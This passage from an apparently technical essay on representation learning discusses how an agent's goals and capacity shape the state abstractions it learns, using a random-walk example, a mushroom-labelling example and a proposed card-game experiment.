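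Their one example is an agent that takes 30 random steps along a line, starting at 0. Its goal is to finish between 1 and 3 and to avoid finishing between −3 and −1. It sorts its possible policies into three groups: those that favour the good region by at least 10 percentage points, those that favour the bad region by that much, and the rest. When the centre of the good region moves from 2 to 2.5, the agent can no longer reach the best group in one step. The algorithm then adds a fourth group between the old behaviour and the desired one, which lets the agent reach the best group in two steps.

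In this framework, changing an agent's goal or limiting how quickly it adapts can create a new distinction. Two agents with the same goal but different limits might therefore have different coarse states. Amir and colleagues didn't compare agents, so the example shows how goals can shape a summary, but not how often different agents' summaries match.

An alternative is to choose summaries by how well they predict. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (October 2026), Kandemir and Çelikok proved that this can go badly wrong if each candidate summary only has to predict its own labels. Suppose an agent finds a mushroom every day, and half of all mushrooms are poisonous. One candidate labels them all "mushroom" and always predicts the next label with certainty. Another labels each one "edible" or "poisonous" and gives each possible next label a probability of 1/2. After 100 mushrooms,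 the first candidate has assigned a probability of 1 to the sequence of labels it observed, while the second has assigned a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to its sequence.

More mushrooms only strengthen the preference for the coarse summary, even though the agent should eat some and leave others. In Kandemir and Çelikok's result, too, a summary that merges states with different best actions can outscore the correct one under every policy, and the labels the agent collects while using it never contradict it. The agent therefore never improves, and its total loss grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

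Their solution is to make all candidates predict the same thing, future reward. If the correct summary is among the candidates and contains everything that rewards depend on, the total loss grows only with the square root of the number of attempts, apart from logarithmic factors, even when the rewards change between attempts. But this solution makes the choice of summary depend on goals again. It also means that agreement between two learners is weak evidence of a useful abstraction, since two agents that predict only their own labels could agree completely on "mushroom".

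### Varying goals and capacity separately

To test the preference model directly, researchers would use a small world in which they can calculate the best summaries, such as the card game. Each learner would have an encoder that emits one of k symbols and a policy that sees only the symbol and the goal. The researchers would independently vary the number of symbols, the number of goals each learner serves, and which goals these are. With one goal per learner, testing 24 goals at three values of k, with ten random starts for each combination, would require 720 very small networks.

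To find out which cards a policy distinguishes, the researchers would replace one card with another and check whether the learner's action changes under any of its goals. Cards that the learner always treats alike belong to the same group. The researchers could then compare these groupings across learners, correcting for the agreement expected by chance.

Partitions can differ without affecting utility, so the researchers should also swap encoders between learners, retrain only the policies and measure how much utility is lost. In the card game, a learner that values prize 4 most should lose 1 unit of utility with a colour encoder, and one that values it least should lose 2 units with a shape encoder.

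With two symbols and one goal per learner, the model predicts that 18 of the 24 goals lead learners to keep colour and 6 lead them to keep shape. As the number of goals per learner rises, almost all learners should keep colour. With four symbols, learners that serve many goals should separate all four cards. Learners with a single goal may still keep only colour or shape, as Johnston and Fusi's one-task networks discarded information despite having plenty of room to keep it.

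The warehouse with keys and codes would be a harder test, because the best summary changes completely between four and five symbols. If a network learned the keys first and kept them after gaining a fifth symbol, that would show that gradual training can preserve a summary that is no longer the best one for the goals. Repeating the tests with different architectures would also help test the convergent abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that architecture matters.

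None of the experiments above does this. Johnston and Fusi, like Vafidis and colleagues, varied the number of tasks but gave their networks ample capacity. Touati and Ollivier varied the dimension but did not compare agents trained for different families of goals.

Some of the necessary tools have existed since at least 2020. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) studied state abstractions for agents that face a distribution of tasks, and developed algorithms that trade off the compression of states against the value of the resulting policy. One parameter controls the amount of compression, so researchers could vary capacity while holding the goals fixed.
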